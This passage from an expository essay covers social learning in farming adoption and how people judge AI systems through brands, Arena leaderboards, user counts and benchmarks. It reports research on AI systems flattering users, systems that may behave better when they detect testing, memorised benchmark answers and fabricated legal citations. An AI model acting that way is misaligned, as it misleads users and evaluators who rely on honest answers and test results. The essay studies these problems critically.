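where B is how strongly copying favours the new practice, whether because its users are prestigious or because the practice itself appeals to people. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to convert. The table compares the two processes when P is 0.2, L is 0.8 and B is 0.6.

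| Year | Everyone relies on their own trials | Everyone copies selectively |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 49% | 4% |
| 6 | 74% | 15% |
| 9 | 87% | 47% |
| 12 | 93% | 87% |
| 15 | 96% | 99% |

Real farmers both copy and experiment. If they do each equally often, Henrich's combined model gives an S-curve only when B is larger than the chance that a trial is conclusive (0.2 in this example). Henrich concludes that copying must usually be the stronger influence, because S-curves are so common.

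He also sees signs of conformity in Iowa's slow start. If the strength of copying stays constant, the ratio of users to non-users grows by roughly the same factor every year. That factor was about 2.7 while use rose from 20 to 99 per cent. At the same pace, only about one farmer in 30,000 would have been using the seed nine years before use reached 20 per cent, which is far less than one person in the two communities. Early growth must therefore have been slower. Conformity would explain this, because it slows the spread of a practice while it is rare.

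To include conformity, Henrich replaces the constant B with b(1 − a) + a(2q − 1), where b is the strength of the other biases and a is the weight people give to popularity. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.2, the practice spreads by itself only once q, the share of people using it, exceeds 30 per cent. Similarly, when governments pay people to adopt an innovation until it catches on, it often does so at between 20 and 30 per cent.

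### Other causes of an S-curve

Henrich's argument depends on trials being equally persuasive every year. If they become more persuasive, adoption can follow an S-curve with a long slow start without any copying. Suppose trials lead 2 per cent of the remaining farmers to adopt a new seed each year for eight years, and then, after the seed improves, half of those remaining each year. The share using it reaches 15 per cent in year eight, 57 per cent in year nine and 95 per cent in year twelve.

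In Iowa, drought probably persuaded many farmers to adopt hybrid maize at the same time, through their own trials as well as their neighbours' fields. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (2008), Sutch argues that early hybrids had only a modest advantage, and that the droughts of 1934 and 1936 changed farmers' minds. The president of a seed company later recalled that in 1936 hybrids in many areas had yielded about twice as much as other maize on the same farm. Most farmers who were testing hybrids had planted only a small area of them, so they could compare the two on their own land. In 1937, the share of Iowa's maize land planted with hybrids rose by about 21 percentage points.

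Salesmen also influenced the spread of hybrid maize. Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading seed company, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, and his department promoted it. The company's salesmen offered reluctant farmers free seed for half their land in return for half of the extra harvest. They usually made this offer to one farmer on each lane, hoping that the neighbours would notice. The neighbours may well have copied a farmer whom the company had chosen for them to see.

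A famous study by James Coleman and colleagues traced the spread of a new antibiotic through doctors' social networks. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien later argued that the doctors' apparent influence on one another disappears once the analysis accounts for drug companies' marketing.

Henrich shows that his model of individual learning doesn't produce an S-curve even when people differ in how much evidence they need before adopting. This counts against a popular explanation of S-curves, that a few bold people adopt early, most adopt later and a few hold out. He concedes that other models of individual learning can produce an S-curve, but says they rely on special assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or their ability to process information. Random copying can also occasionally produce one by chance, though mainly in small groups. He adds that the research mostly covers innovations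 that succeeded, because an invention that nobody copies, such as a poor farmer's, never spreads and so isn't studied.

Even where farmers do learn from others, an S-shaped adoption curve can't show whether they carefully compare their neighbours' profits or follow the crowd, because both would produce much the same curve. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whose results each farmer saw and what he did next.

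### Pineapples in Ghana

In the 1990s farmers in southern Ghana began to replace their traditional mixture of maize and cassava with pineapples for export to Europe. In the villages studied in *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008), the share of farmers growing pineapples rose from under 10 per cent in 1990 to more than 46 per cent in 1997. The growers disagreed about how much fertiliser to use, so they had good reason to watch one another.

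Neighbours may behave alike just because they face the same conditions, as in the laboratory farming game. If good rain makes fertiliser more profitable on one side of a village, a farmer there who uses more of it soon after his neighbour does well may be copying him or responding to the same rain.

Conley and Udry separated these explanations by finding out who talked to whom. Between 1996 and 1998, interviewers visited 180 households about every six weeks. They asked each farmer about seven others picked at random from the same village, including whether he had ever gone to that person for advice about his farm. Many of the resulting links connected farmers whose plots were far apart, which made it possible to distinguish the effect of advice from the effect of shared conditions. (Farmers rarely learned about a third person's results in conversation, because the villagers considered such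 talk improper gossip.)

Timing also helped. Farmers in the area plant pineapples all year round, so a farmer often saw someone else's harvest between two of his own plantings. Conley and Udry estimated the profit he would have expected from that harvest by taking the median profit on nearby plots planted at about the same time with similar fertiliser use. A higher profit counted as good news about the amount of fertiliser the other farmer had used. For a farmer who saw good news, they calculated

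M = (neighbour's fertiliser − farmer's previous fertiliser) ÷ farmer's experience.

M is zero if there was no good news. For a farmer who used one unit per plant, M is positive if he sees someone prosper with five, so he should use more, and negative if he sees someone prosper with none, so he should use less. Dividing by experience reflects the assumption that experienced growers learn less from any one harvest.

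They then tested whether M predicted the farmer's next change in fertiliser use. To control for rain, soil and pests, they mainly used the amount of fertiliser that farmers within a kilometre were using at about the same time. They also controlled for wealth, soil type, clan, church and the behaviour of people with whom the farmer had financial ties.

Farmers did move towards the amounts that had done surprisingly well. An increase of one standard deviation in M went with an increase of about 4 cedis' worth of fertiliser per plant, twice the average use. For a typical farmer, who had a 13 per cent chance of starting or stopping fertiliser use, an increase of one standard deviation in bad news about the amount he was using raised that chance by 59 percentage points.

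Farmers who had recently taken up pineapples responded to other growers' surprisingly high profits, but experienced growers showed no sign of doing so. The newer growers responded mainly to the results of experienced growers and of people about as wealthy as themselves. This fits payoff bias better than a general tendency to imitate the rich. But the study measures only responses to surprising profits, so it doesn't test whether people also copied prestigious farmers whose profits were ordinary.

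Conley and Udry checked their method on the maize and cassava mixture, which farmers had grown since the 1930s and already understood. They found no sign that farmers changed how much labour they used after an adviser made a surprising profit. But when they treated physical neighbours as advisers, an increase of one standard deviation in good news went with extra labour worth about a third of the average amount. Shared growing conditions had produced what looked like social learning, and they could also mislead other studies that assume people learn from whoever lives nearby.

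The sample is small, with 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers. Farmers also choose their advisers, and may choose people who resemble them in ways the researchers didn't measure. But the result held when Conley and Udry replaced the reported links with links predicted from characteristics such as distance, age and clan. Farmers also increased their fertiliser after good news about large amounts and reduced it after good news about small ones. It is hard to see why similarity between farmers and their advisers would produce changes in both directions.

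### When a neighbour's farm is different

Neighbours' results are less useful if the same seed performs differently on each farm. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, studied this with data from India's Green Revolution, when farmers adopted high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions than in the wheat regions, and the new rice was also sensitive to features of a farm that others couldn't easily see. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, while rice growers responded less and experimented more on their own land.

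A small calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose the gain from a new seed has one part that is the same on every farm, with a variance of 4, and another that depends on the farm. The second part has a variance of 1 in a village where the farms are similar and 11 in a village where they differ greatly. Chance adds a separate error with a variance of 5 to each harvest. The table shows how much of a farmer's uncertainty about his own gain different kinds of evidence would remove.

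| Evidence | Similar farms | Very different farms |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour's harvest | 32% | 5% |
| Average of ten neighbours' harvests | 70% | 19% |
| One trial on his own farm | 50% | 75% |

When farms are similar, a farmer learns more from watching ten neighbours than from running a trial of his own. If the farms are very different, even a thousand neighbours would remove only about 27 per cent of his uncertainty, because their average result doesn't show how his land differs from theirs.

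In a 1995 study using Indian data, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that both a farmer's own experience and his neighbours' experience with the new seeds raised his profits from them, and that not knowing how to manage the seeds had held back adoption. They had to treat the whole village as each farmer's source of information, so their evidence that particular people learned from one another is less direct than the evidence from Ghana.

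Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers did not fully take into account how much the rest of the village would learn from their trials. Suppose a trial costs a family 10 and the knowledge is worth 6 to each of five families, including the one that runs it. The village would gain 30 at a cost of 10, but the family that ran the trial would lose 4, so no family has a reason to go first. Someone who invents an arrowhead in the laboratory while everyone else waits to copy it faces the same problem.

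In a 2006 study of farmers in Mozambique who had the chance to grow sunflowers, Oriana Bandiera and Imran Rasul found a pattern consistent with such waiting. Farmers were more likely to adopt the crop if a few of their friends and relatives had adopted it, but less likely if many had. The first few adopters may provide useful information, while a large number may tempt a farmer to wait and learn from their results before trying the crop. A simple conformist would have been most likely to adopt when nearly everyone else had. However, the study compares farmers who already had different numbers of adopting friends, and the researchers knew only how many adopters each farmer knew, not who they were. They therefore couldn't separate learning from shared conditions the way Conley and Udry did.

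### Choosing who demonstrates

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of shared conditions by choosing at random which villages receive which kind of demonstrator. Ariel BenYishay and Mushfiq Mobarak (2019) did this in 120 villages in Malawi. The demonstrators promoted techniques that included pit planting, in which farmers plant maize in shallow, water-collecting pits instead of on ridges. Some villages had a government adviser as demonstrator, some had a single "lead farmer", usually someone of higher standing, and some had five "peer farmers" who were more like everyone else. In a random half of the villages, demonstrators could earn a small reward if their neighbours learned about the techniques or adopted them.

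Peer farmers were the most effective demonstrators when they could earn the reward, whereas lead farmers should have been if prestige were the most important cue. Without the reward, peer farmers did little to spread the techniques, partly because they were less likely to use them on their own land. Farmers found demonstrators from their own group, or with similar farming conditions, most convincing, which agrees with Munshi's findings. The comparison with lead farmers is less clear, because villages with peer farmers had five demonstrators and those with a lead farmer had only one.

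The number of demonstrators may matter a great deal. Beaman, BenYishay, Magruder and Mobarak (2021) mapped social networks in 200 Malawian villages and trained two farmers in each to use pit planting. The government's adviser picked the farmers as usual in some villages, while in others the researchers used models of how information spreads to pick people central to the network. Pit planting spread further when the trained farmers were central, and the results suggested that many people needed to hear from more than one user before trying it.

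If people do need two sources, the choice of demonstrators can determine whether a technique spreads. Suppose two trained farmers each talk regularly with ten of a village's hundred households. If their circles are unrelated, on average only one household hears from both. If the circles share six households, six hear from both and can start persuading others. An equally good technique could therefore fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

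Information doesn't always change what farmers do. Conley and Udry describe an experiment in western Kenya by Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson, who told randomly chosen farmers how profitable fertiliser was and recorded who knew whom. Neither neighbours' results nor farmers' own experience had much influence on fertiliser use.

### Did the adopters gain?

Farmers can copy a neighbour and still lose money. In Iowa's official yield tests between 1926 and 1933, hybrid maize yielded on average about 9 per cent more than ordinary maize, well below the 15 to 20 per cent that the economist Zvi Griliches assumed in a famous study of its spread. Sutch estimates that a typical farmer could expect less than four extra bushels an acre, and a very good one perhaps six. Enough hybrid seed for an acre cost about $3. When maize sold for 32 cents a bushel, in the worst of the Depression,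 a farmer needed more than nine extra bushels an acre to pay for the seed.

That calculation depends heavily on the price of maize. At 80 cents a bushel, which farmers had received in the late 1920s, four extra bushels would have covered $3 worth of seed. Farmers who accepted the free-seed offer took little risk. But Sutch's figures make it doubtful that farmers who paid full price in the early 1930s were copying a profitable practice. Later adopters did better because the seed improved. When researchers grew 41 of one company's hybrids side by side, all introduced between 1934 and 1989, yields rose by more than a bushel an acre with each later year of introduction.

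Prestige can also spread techniques that suit the admired farmer but not his imitators. Henrich cites a Dutch study by Anne van den Ban, which found that small-farm owners copied prestigious large-farm owners even when the methods were clearly unsuitable for a small farm.

The Ghanaian growers copied specific results, which should have made such mistakes less likely, but half of them saw only one other harvest between plantings. Conley and Udry believe that nearly everyone was using too little fertiliser, so a surprisingly good harvest with little or none could mislead them. About a quarter of the farmers used more after seeing good results from larger amounts, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many used less after seeing good results from small amounts, and their profits grew by 62 cedis. The farmers weren't randomly assigned to see different results,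 so we can't attribute the whole difference in profits to fertiliser.

When researchers returned several years later, almost all the pineapple growers were using some fertiliser. The farmers who had cut back seem to have corrected their mistake, but it isn't clear how. They may have watched more harvests, learned from their own losses or taken advice from exporters, who had begun contracting with local growers by then.

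## What do leaderboards and brand names tell a person choosing an AI system?

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a rash or a contract can't see how the system produced its answer and often can't tell whether the answer is right, whereas a pineapple grower in Ghana could at least see his neighbour's harvest. To choose a system, she can go by the maker's name, which works much like prestige, or by a leaderboard, a public ranking of AI systems by test scores or users' votes, which looks more like a record of success.

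### Trust before and after use

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026 who had used an AI assistant in the past month. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent, Google's Gemini for 25 per cent and Anthropic's Claude for 7 per cent. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted platforms. The equivalent figures were 60 per cent for Gemini and 41 per cent for Claude. Among Claude's users, 76 per cent ranked it in their top three.

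Zou, who works for the company Profound, concludes that newer platforms have to earn trust through use, while OpenAI and Google plausibly benefit from their names. However, trust in ChatGPT was also 24 points higher among users than non-users, which puts its users at about 78 per cent, so Claude's users were no more trusting than ChatGPT's. The two platforms differ mainly in how much non-users trust them, and the two groups of non-users are hard to compare. Only about 260 respondents knew of ChatGPT and hadn't used it in the past month, compared with roughly 900 for Claude, and people who use AI assistants but avoid the most popular one may be unusual.

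People who already trust Claude may be more likely to use it, so the gap in trust between users and non-users may not come from experience. About 43 per cent of those who knew of Claude used it, which, combined with the trust figures, suggests that 56 of every 100 trusted it. If those 56 had trusted it from the start and were two and a half times as likely as the others to use it, the survey would show the same trust levels, 41 per cent among non-users and 76 per cent among users, without anyone having changed their mind. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't separate these explanations.

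People who trust a company don't necessarily know what it does. More than 80 per cent of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 per cent did not know whether their own assistant's maker trained on those conversations.

A brand name also covers many different systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 public Google systems on a single leaderboard in the first three months of 2025, from small free ones to the company's most advanced. Someone who has heard that "Google's AI" is excellent may therefore be using a Google system that is not.

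### What eight researchers do

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox*, and seven chose AI systems mainly on the advice of peers. One estimated that such advice accounted for 90 per cent of their usage. Seven also relied heavily on testing systems themselves, and several waited for others to adopt a new system before trying it.

Peers' advice is valuable if they have tested the system on similar work. If each waits to see what the others choose, a laboratory can settle on a system that only the first few people examined, much as in an information cascade. One researcher in the study chose ChatGPT because it was the first system to catch on among colleagues.

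Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, most of whom expressed distrust of leaderboards. Five had barely known that leaderboards existed, and only three were recorded as using them to narrow their options before testing. The paradox the paper describes, in which researchers distrust leaderboards but keep using them, may therefore not describe most of the eight. The interviewers showed everyone examples, so some of the opinions may have been first impressions. All eight preferred rankings based on people's votes to rankings based on fixed tests, partly because test scores meant little to those outside the field. "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%," said one, referring to a well-known multiple-choice test.

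The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited it through one university department and participants' contacts, but it suggests that social pressure varies between fields. All three specialists in language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their work with the top-ranked systems. Researchers who study how people use computers reported no such pressure.

### From votes to a ranking

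A test-based leaderboard gives every system the same questions and ranks the systems by the share they answer correctly. This works only for questions whose answers can be checked, and developers can train their systems on the same questions or similar ones.

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena, uses votes instead. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed systems and picks the better one. Hiding the names prevents a famous brand from influencing the vote, just as hiding authors' names kept reputation from influencing one committee in the conference experiment that Skinner cited.

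Counting each system's wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then multiplies each strength by about 174 and adds 1,000 to get a score. If system A wins 64 of its 100 contests with B, its odds of winning are 64/36, or 1.78, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.575. A's score should be about 100 points (0.575 × 174) above B's.

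If B is also 100 points above a third system, C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if no one has compared the two. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of systems without comparing every pair.

Small differences in score mean very little to a user. A system with a 17-point lead should win 52.4 per cent of contests. A lead of that size can separate systems by several places in the ranking, but a user would have to compare about 1,700 pairs of answers to distinguish it clearly from chance. Sadeghi and colleagues also cite research in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed which system came first.

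### Picking the best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a system on Chatbot Arena under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous systems who had made them. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 systems, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic laboratories.

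The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, for the same reason that a village's best performer in one season is often lucky. The table shows the expected size of this effect if each version receives 3,000 votes, which leaves a typical error of about 6 points in its score.

| Private versions tested | Expected gain if all are equally good | Expected gain if their true scores typically differ from the average by 20 | Part of the second gain due to luck |
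|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

When the versions really differ, most of the gain comes from the company finding one that voters like better, rather than from luck, so more votes don't remove the advantage. The ranking is still misleading as a comparison between companies, because a rival with equally good versions may have tested only one.

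The size of the gain depends on how much the versions differ. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, but in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. A typical version's true score would have to be about 65 points from the average to produce the first gain, and about 26 points from it to produce the second.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the larger figure. It said the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, so the simulated gain had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better system, and that helping companies find their best system is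 good.

LMArena is right that the figure of 100 depends on an assumption, and its own figure is close to the 14 points in the table for 50 equally good versions. But LMArena assumes in its reply that a system that wins more votes is better, and a user needs to know whether that is true. A company that tries 27 versions also still has an unfair advantage over one that tries a single version.

The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same system twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other systems in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. Identical systems would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in four, so anyone who can choose to publish the higher score gains an advantage. The experiment gives no reason to think the votes were faulty. Two slightly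 different versions of a larger system scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine systems in between.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has systems on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on companies to supply systems. LMArena says its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and allowed any company to submit as many versions as LMArena had room for.

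The version on a leaderboard may also differ from the one that users get. Sadeghi and colleagues write that Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that differed substantially from the one it released. A person who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have been relying on the results of a different version.

### What has changed since 2025

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the rules of April 2026, which deal with some of these problems. If a company tests a system anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. Companies that offer a system on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same one, and Arena removes the system from the ranking if the released version turns out to be different. Arena also keeps a public list of the systems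 it has retired.

Fresh votes correct for lucky scores, but a company can still gain by choosing the best of several versions that really differ. Arena lets companies test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before the test is over. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withholding scores and a public limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time. Arena sets no such limit and says only that testing is subject to its system's constraints, so a reader of the ranking can't tell whether a score is the best of two or the best of thirty.

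### Who asks the questions?

A company that knows what Arena's visitors ask can prepare its models for those questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Of the requests made in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word the following month.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small system, changing only the share of training material that came from Arena. They tested the copies on 500 difficult requests from Arena's users, and another AI system judged the answers.

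| Share of training material from Arena | Contests won against a Meta system of similar size | Score on the multiple-choice test MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies became much better at the kind of request Arena's users make but no better on the general test. LMArena objected that the experiment included no human votes. The researchers chose those 500 requests because rankings based on them had agreed almost perfectly with the human ranking. But that agreement was measured on systems trained in many different ways, and it might not hold for one trained to do well on Arena's requests. The experiment shows that practice can raise a score without improving general knowledge, but not how many places a system would gain on the real leaderboard.

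Arena's visitors aren't typical users, either. Singh and colleagues say they tend to be software developers and to like puzzles and mathematics. Among 33,000 requests the operator released, dozens mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A literature teacher could reasonably give the ranking less weight than a programmer does. Arena also publishes separate rankings for some languages and kinds of request, which help if one matches her work.

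The questions people ask change over time, which can make old scores misleading. In one of the researchers' simulations, system B beats system D 90 per cent of the time on one kind of task, but D beats B 80 per cent of the time on another. Suppose the site retires D while most visitors are still asking for the first kind. D's score will still reflect its early defeats after the second kind becomes more common. Of 243 public systems, 205 had played hardly any contests in the seven weeks up to late April 2025, although the official list of retired systems had only 47 names. Readers can see from Arena's new list which scores are out of date, but not what those systems would score today.

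### What people reward when they vote

A voter can only reward what she notices. She can tell whether a computer program works by running it, but if she asks whether she treated her sister badly, she may prefer the answer that makes her feel better.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how people respond to flattering answers from AI systems. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes that members of an online forum had judged to be the fault of the person who posted about them. They then read an AI system's answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the system to treat the person's actions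 as either reasonable or unreasonable.

| Compared with people who received critical answers, those who received flattering ones | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| rated the quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| trusted the system's competence | 6% more | 8% more |
| trusted its morals | 6% more | 9% more |
| were willing to use it again | 13% more | 13% more |
| believed they were in the right | 62% more | 25% more |
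| were willing to make amends | 28% less | 10% less |

People trusted the flattering system more than the critical one, and it made them less willing to apologise. They called the two systems objective or fair about equally often, so they apparently didn't recognise the flattery.

The comparison was between praise and blame, with no neutral answers, so part of the effect may come from people's dislike of a system that always criticised them. In the second experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to trust a system that took their side.

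Even a weak preference for flattery would matter on a leaderboard, though the participants weren't voting on one. Suppose two systems are equally good, and one starts to flatter its users and raises its share of wins from 50 to 55 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score rises by 35 points, slightly more than the expected gain in the table above from testing ten private versions. The ranking would accurately reflect voters' preferences, but a person looking for honest advice would do worse by following it.

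Developers also use people's ratings to train their systems, so a preference for flattery can shape a system before it reaches any leaderboard. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 systems in use in 2025 on 2,000 cases in which an online forum had blamed the writer. On average, the systems said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of them. The forum's verdicts are a rough standard, but they are unlikely to be wrong half the time.

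### One system, two scores

Fixed tests avoid the problem of flattery, because a right answer counts as right whether or not anyone likes it. But the scores still depend on how the tester sets up the test. For example, a system might solve 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with the standard software that the tester uses for every company's system, but 95 per cent with software that its maker designed for it.

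Both scores would be valid. The lower one would be the right one for comparing the system with its rivals, while the higher one would show what the system can do with tools designed for it, which matters more to a customer who will have those tools. A buyer who compared the higher score with a rival's score from the standard software would be partly comparing software. Even small changes to ordinary tests can matter. Sadeghi and colleagues cite a study in which reordering the answer options substantially altered the ranking.

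The test may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI systems repair real software, using automatic checks on the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. The checks rejected correct solutions to at least 59.4 per cent of these problems. OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the test's problems during training, and said the test was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

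The 138 problems were 27.6 per cent of the set, so the faulty ones make up about 16 per cent of the whole. If their checks rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and a higher score would suggest that the system had memorised the expected answers. Some correct solutions probably pass, so there is no exact limit. But the situation resembles the one Denrell and Liu described, in which the best result can be a worse sign than the one just below it.

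### Does a high score mean that a system is safe?

Someone who reads that a system ranks first on a leaderboard may assume that it is also honest, careful with dangerous requests and unlikely to do harm. People make the same kind of assumption when they ask the best hunter about manioc. In both cases, the assumption is reliable only if being good at one thing correlates with being good at the other.

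*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many AI systems' results on ordinary tests into a single measure of ability, and compared it with the same systems' results on tests that researchers used to measure safety. Many of the safety tests correlated strongly with ability. More capable systems did better on them whether or not their makers had done anything about safety, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. On some other safety tests the correlation was weak or negative, for example because more capable systems knew more about how to make weapons.

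One way to allow for this is to compare a system's safety score with the score its ability predicts. Suppose a safety test has a correlation of 0.8 with ability. A system 2 standard deviations above average in ability should score 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average on the test, so a result of 1.6 is no evidence that its makers worked on safety. A system only 0.5 above average in ability should score 0.4, so a result of 1.2 would be some evidence that its makers did.

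The first system still has the higher score, and a user may not care why. If the test measures whether a system repeats common falsehoods, she benefits from hearing fewer of them, even if the only reason is that the system knows more. Ren and colleagues' criticism matters more to someone who wants to know whether a company takes safety seriously, or how its system will behave in situations that the test doesn't cover.

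The 2025 results on flattery give another reason not to treat ability as a substitute for safety. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 systems, including GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest, and much smaller ones, and found that flattery was common across the group. Widely used systems from leading companies therefore had a fault that neither a brand name nor a high rank would have revealed, though the averages don't show whether the more capable systems flattered people more or less than the others.

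People can partly check ability themselves. Suppose one assistant can do 80 per cent of a person's usual tasks and another can do 60 per cent. If she tries both on 20 of those tasks and can recognise a good result, the better assistant will score higher about nine times in ten. She could use a leaderboard to pick the two candidates and her own trial to choose between them, as several of the computer scientists did.

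She learns almost nothing about rare harm from the same trial. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand, she has only a 2 per cent chance of seeing it in 20 conversations, and she might not recognise it if she did. Professional testers can run many thousands of conversations, though a system that can detect testing may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. The user can judge ability for herself, as a cook can taste bitterness in manioc, but she is unlikely to notice the rare failures, much as the cook can't taste the cyanide that remains after the bitterness has gone.

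## What do user counts and agreement among AI systems show?

Someone who can't test an AI system for rare failures may be reassured by the millions of people who already use it, or she may ask several systems and trust the answer most of them give. In both cases she is following a majority, so Condorcet's conditions matter again. She needs to know how many separate judgements she is relying on, and whether the judges could have noticed a mistake.

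### How many decisions make up a user count?

Suppose a town has 1,000 users of assistant A and 200 users of assistant B. Of A's users, 500 have it because it came with their phones, 300 because three employers bought it for their staff, and 160 because their friends had it. The other 40 tried both assistants and preferred A. Of B's users, 60 tried both and preferred B, and 140 chose it because it was cheap. A has five times as many users, but 60 of the 100 people who tried both preferred B.

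The 500 people who got A with their phones would have got it whether it was good or bad, so, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, they add no evidence. The 300 employees got A through only three decisions, made by employers who may have cared more about price or security than about accurate answers. People who didn't choose A can still stop using it, so those who stay presumably don't find it useless. But staying is weak evidence if leaving means buying another phone or arguing with an employer.

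Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI systems, publishes two measures of popularity: downloads over the past 30 days and the total number of "likes". *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 systems on the site, all at least six months old and with at least two likes. Rankings by the two measures had a correlation of only 0.36, so which systems count as popular depends heavily on the measure.

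Neither measure counts independent judgements. Downloads include automatic requests from programs. If a company's program fetches a system every hour and each request counts, it adds 720 downloads a month, as many as 720 people trying the system once. Someone could also do this deliberately to inflate the count. A like requires a logged-in user to click a button, so it is closer to a judgement, though not necessarily a careful one. Wu and colleagues did not look for deliberate inflation. They got much the same results when they excluded the most-downloaded 1 per cent of systems, so a few enormous counts did not produce their findings, but smaller counts could still be inflated.

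They compared the most popular tenth of systems with the least popular four fifths. Popular systems had longer descriptions, with a median of 451 words against 234 when popularity was measured by downloads, and their descriptions contained more code examples and more links to research papers. Given one popular and one unpopular system, a statistical model using 26 such features would rank the popular one higher about 86 per cent of the time for downloads and 85 per cent for likes.

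None of those features measures how good a system's answers are. They could be indirect signs of quality, because a developer who writes a careful description may also build a better system. But a clear description also makes a system easier to find and try, and developers have a reason to improve the description of a system that is already popular. The study can't separate these causes. Visitors can also sort systems by downloads or likes, so an early lead can grow as it could in the Music Lab.

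### What can users notice?

When an assistant writes a program that doesn't run, its user finds out at once. Someone who gets bad advice about a contract may not find out for years, and may recommend the assistant to friends in the meantime.

*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers the topics people raised in 662 Hugging Face discussions about 38 systems. About half concerned getting access to a system, running it, adapting it or understanding its instructions. Only 40 of 781 topics (5 per cent) concerned reliability, and nearly all of those were visible bugs and errors. People mentioned the quality of the output 53 times, but 46 of these comments were about systems that also handle images, sound or video, where faults are often easy to notice. These users are mostly people who install AI systems themselves, and they may discuss accuracy elsewhere. Still, the pattern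 is consistent with people complaining mainly about problems they can see.

Ordinary users also rely on what they can see. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used AI systems to classify about 230,000 Reddit posts and found that personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting AI. Personal experience is a good reason to trust an assistant with tasks whose results the user can judge.

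Law is harder to judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 systems that had no internet access. The systems answered 737 of these in their own words. Two AI systems, one of them among the 15 tested, scored those answers from 0 to 1 for how directly they addressed the question and how well their facts matched an expert's answer. No system averaged more than about 0.45 for facts. Systems that scored higher for directness tended to score lower for facts, with a correlation of −0.46. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest score for directness, 0.82, but only 0.34 for facts, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 for directness and 0.45 for facts.

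Someone who knows no law can tell whether an answer addresses her question. If she chose between those two systems on that basis, she would choose the less accurate one. In a smaller sample of answers, only about half of the laws and rulings the systems cited were correct. The rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. A lawyer could check the citations, but a lay user might take a precise citation as a sign of care.

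The low scores for facts may exaggerate how bad the answers were, because an answer could lose marks by omitting something the expert had included, and longer answers tended to score higher. The ranking is more reliable, because legal experts who scored a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer produced nearly the same order. Many satisfied users would therefore be good evidence that an assistant is easy to use and understands questions, but poor evidence that it knows Colombian law.

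### What happens when colleagues stop checking?

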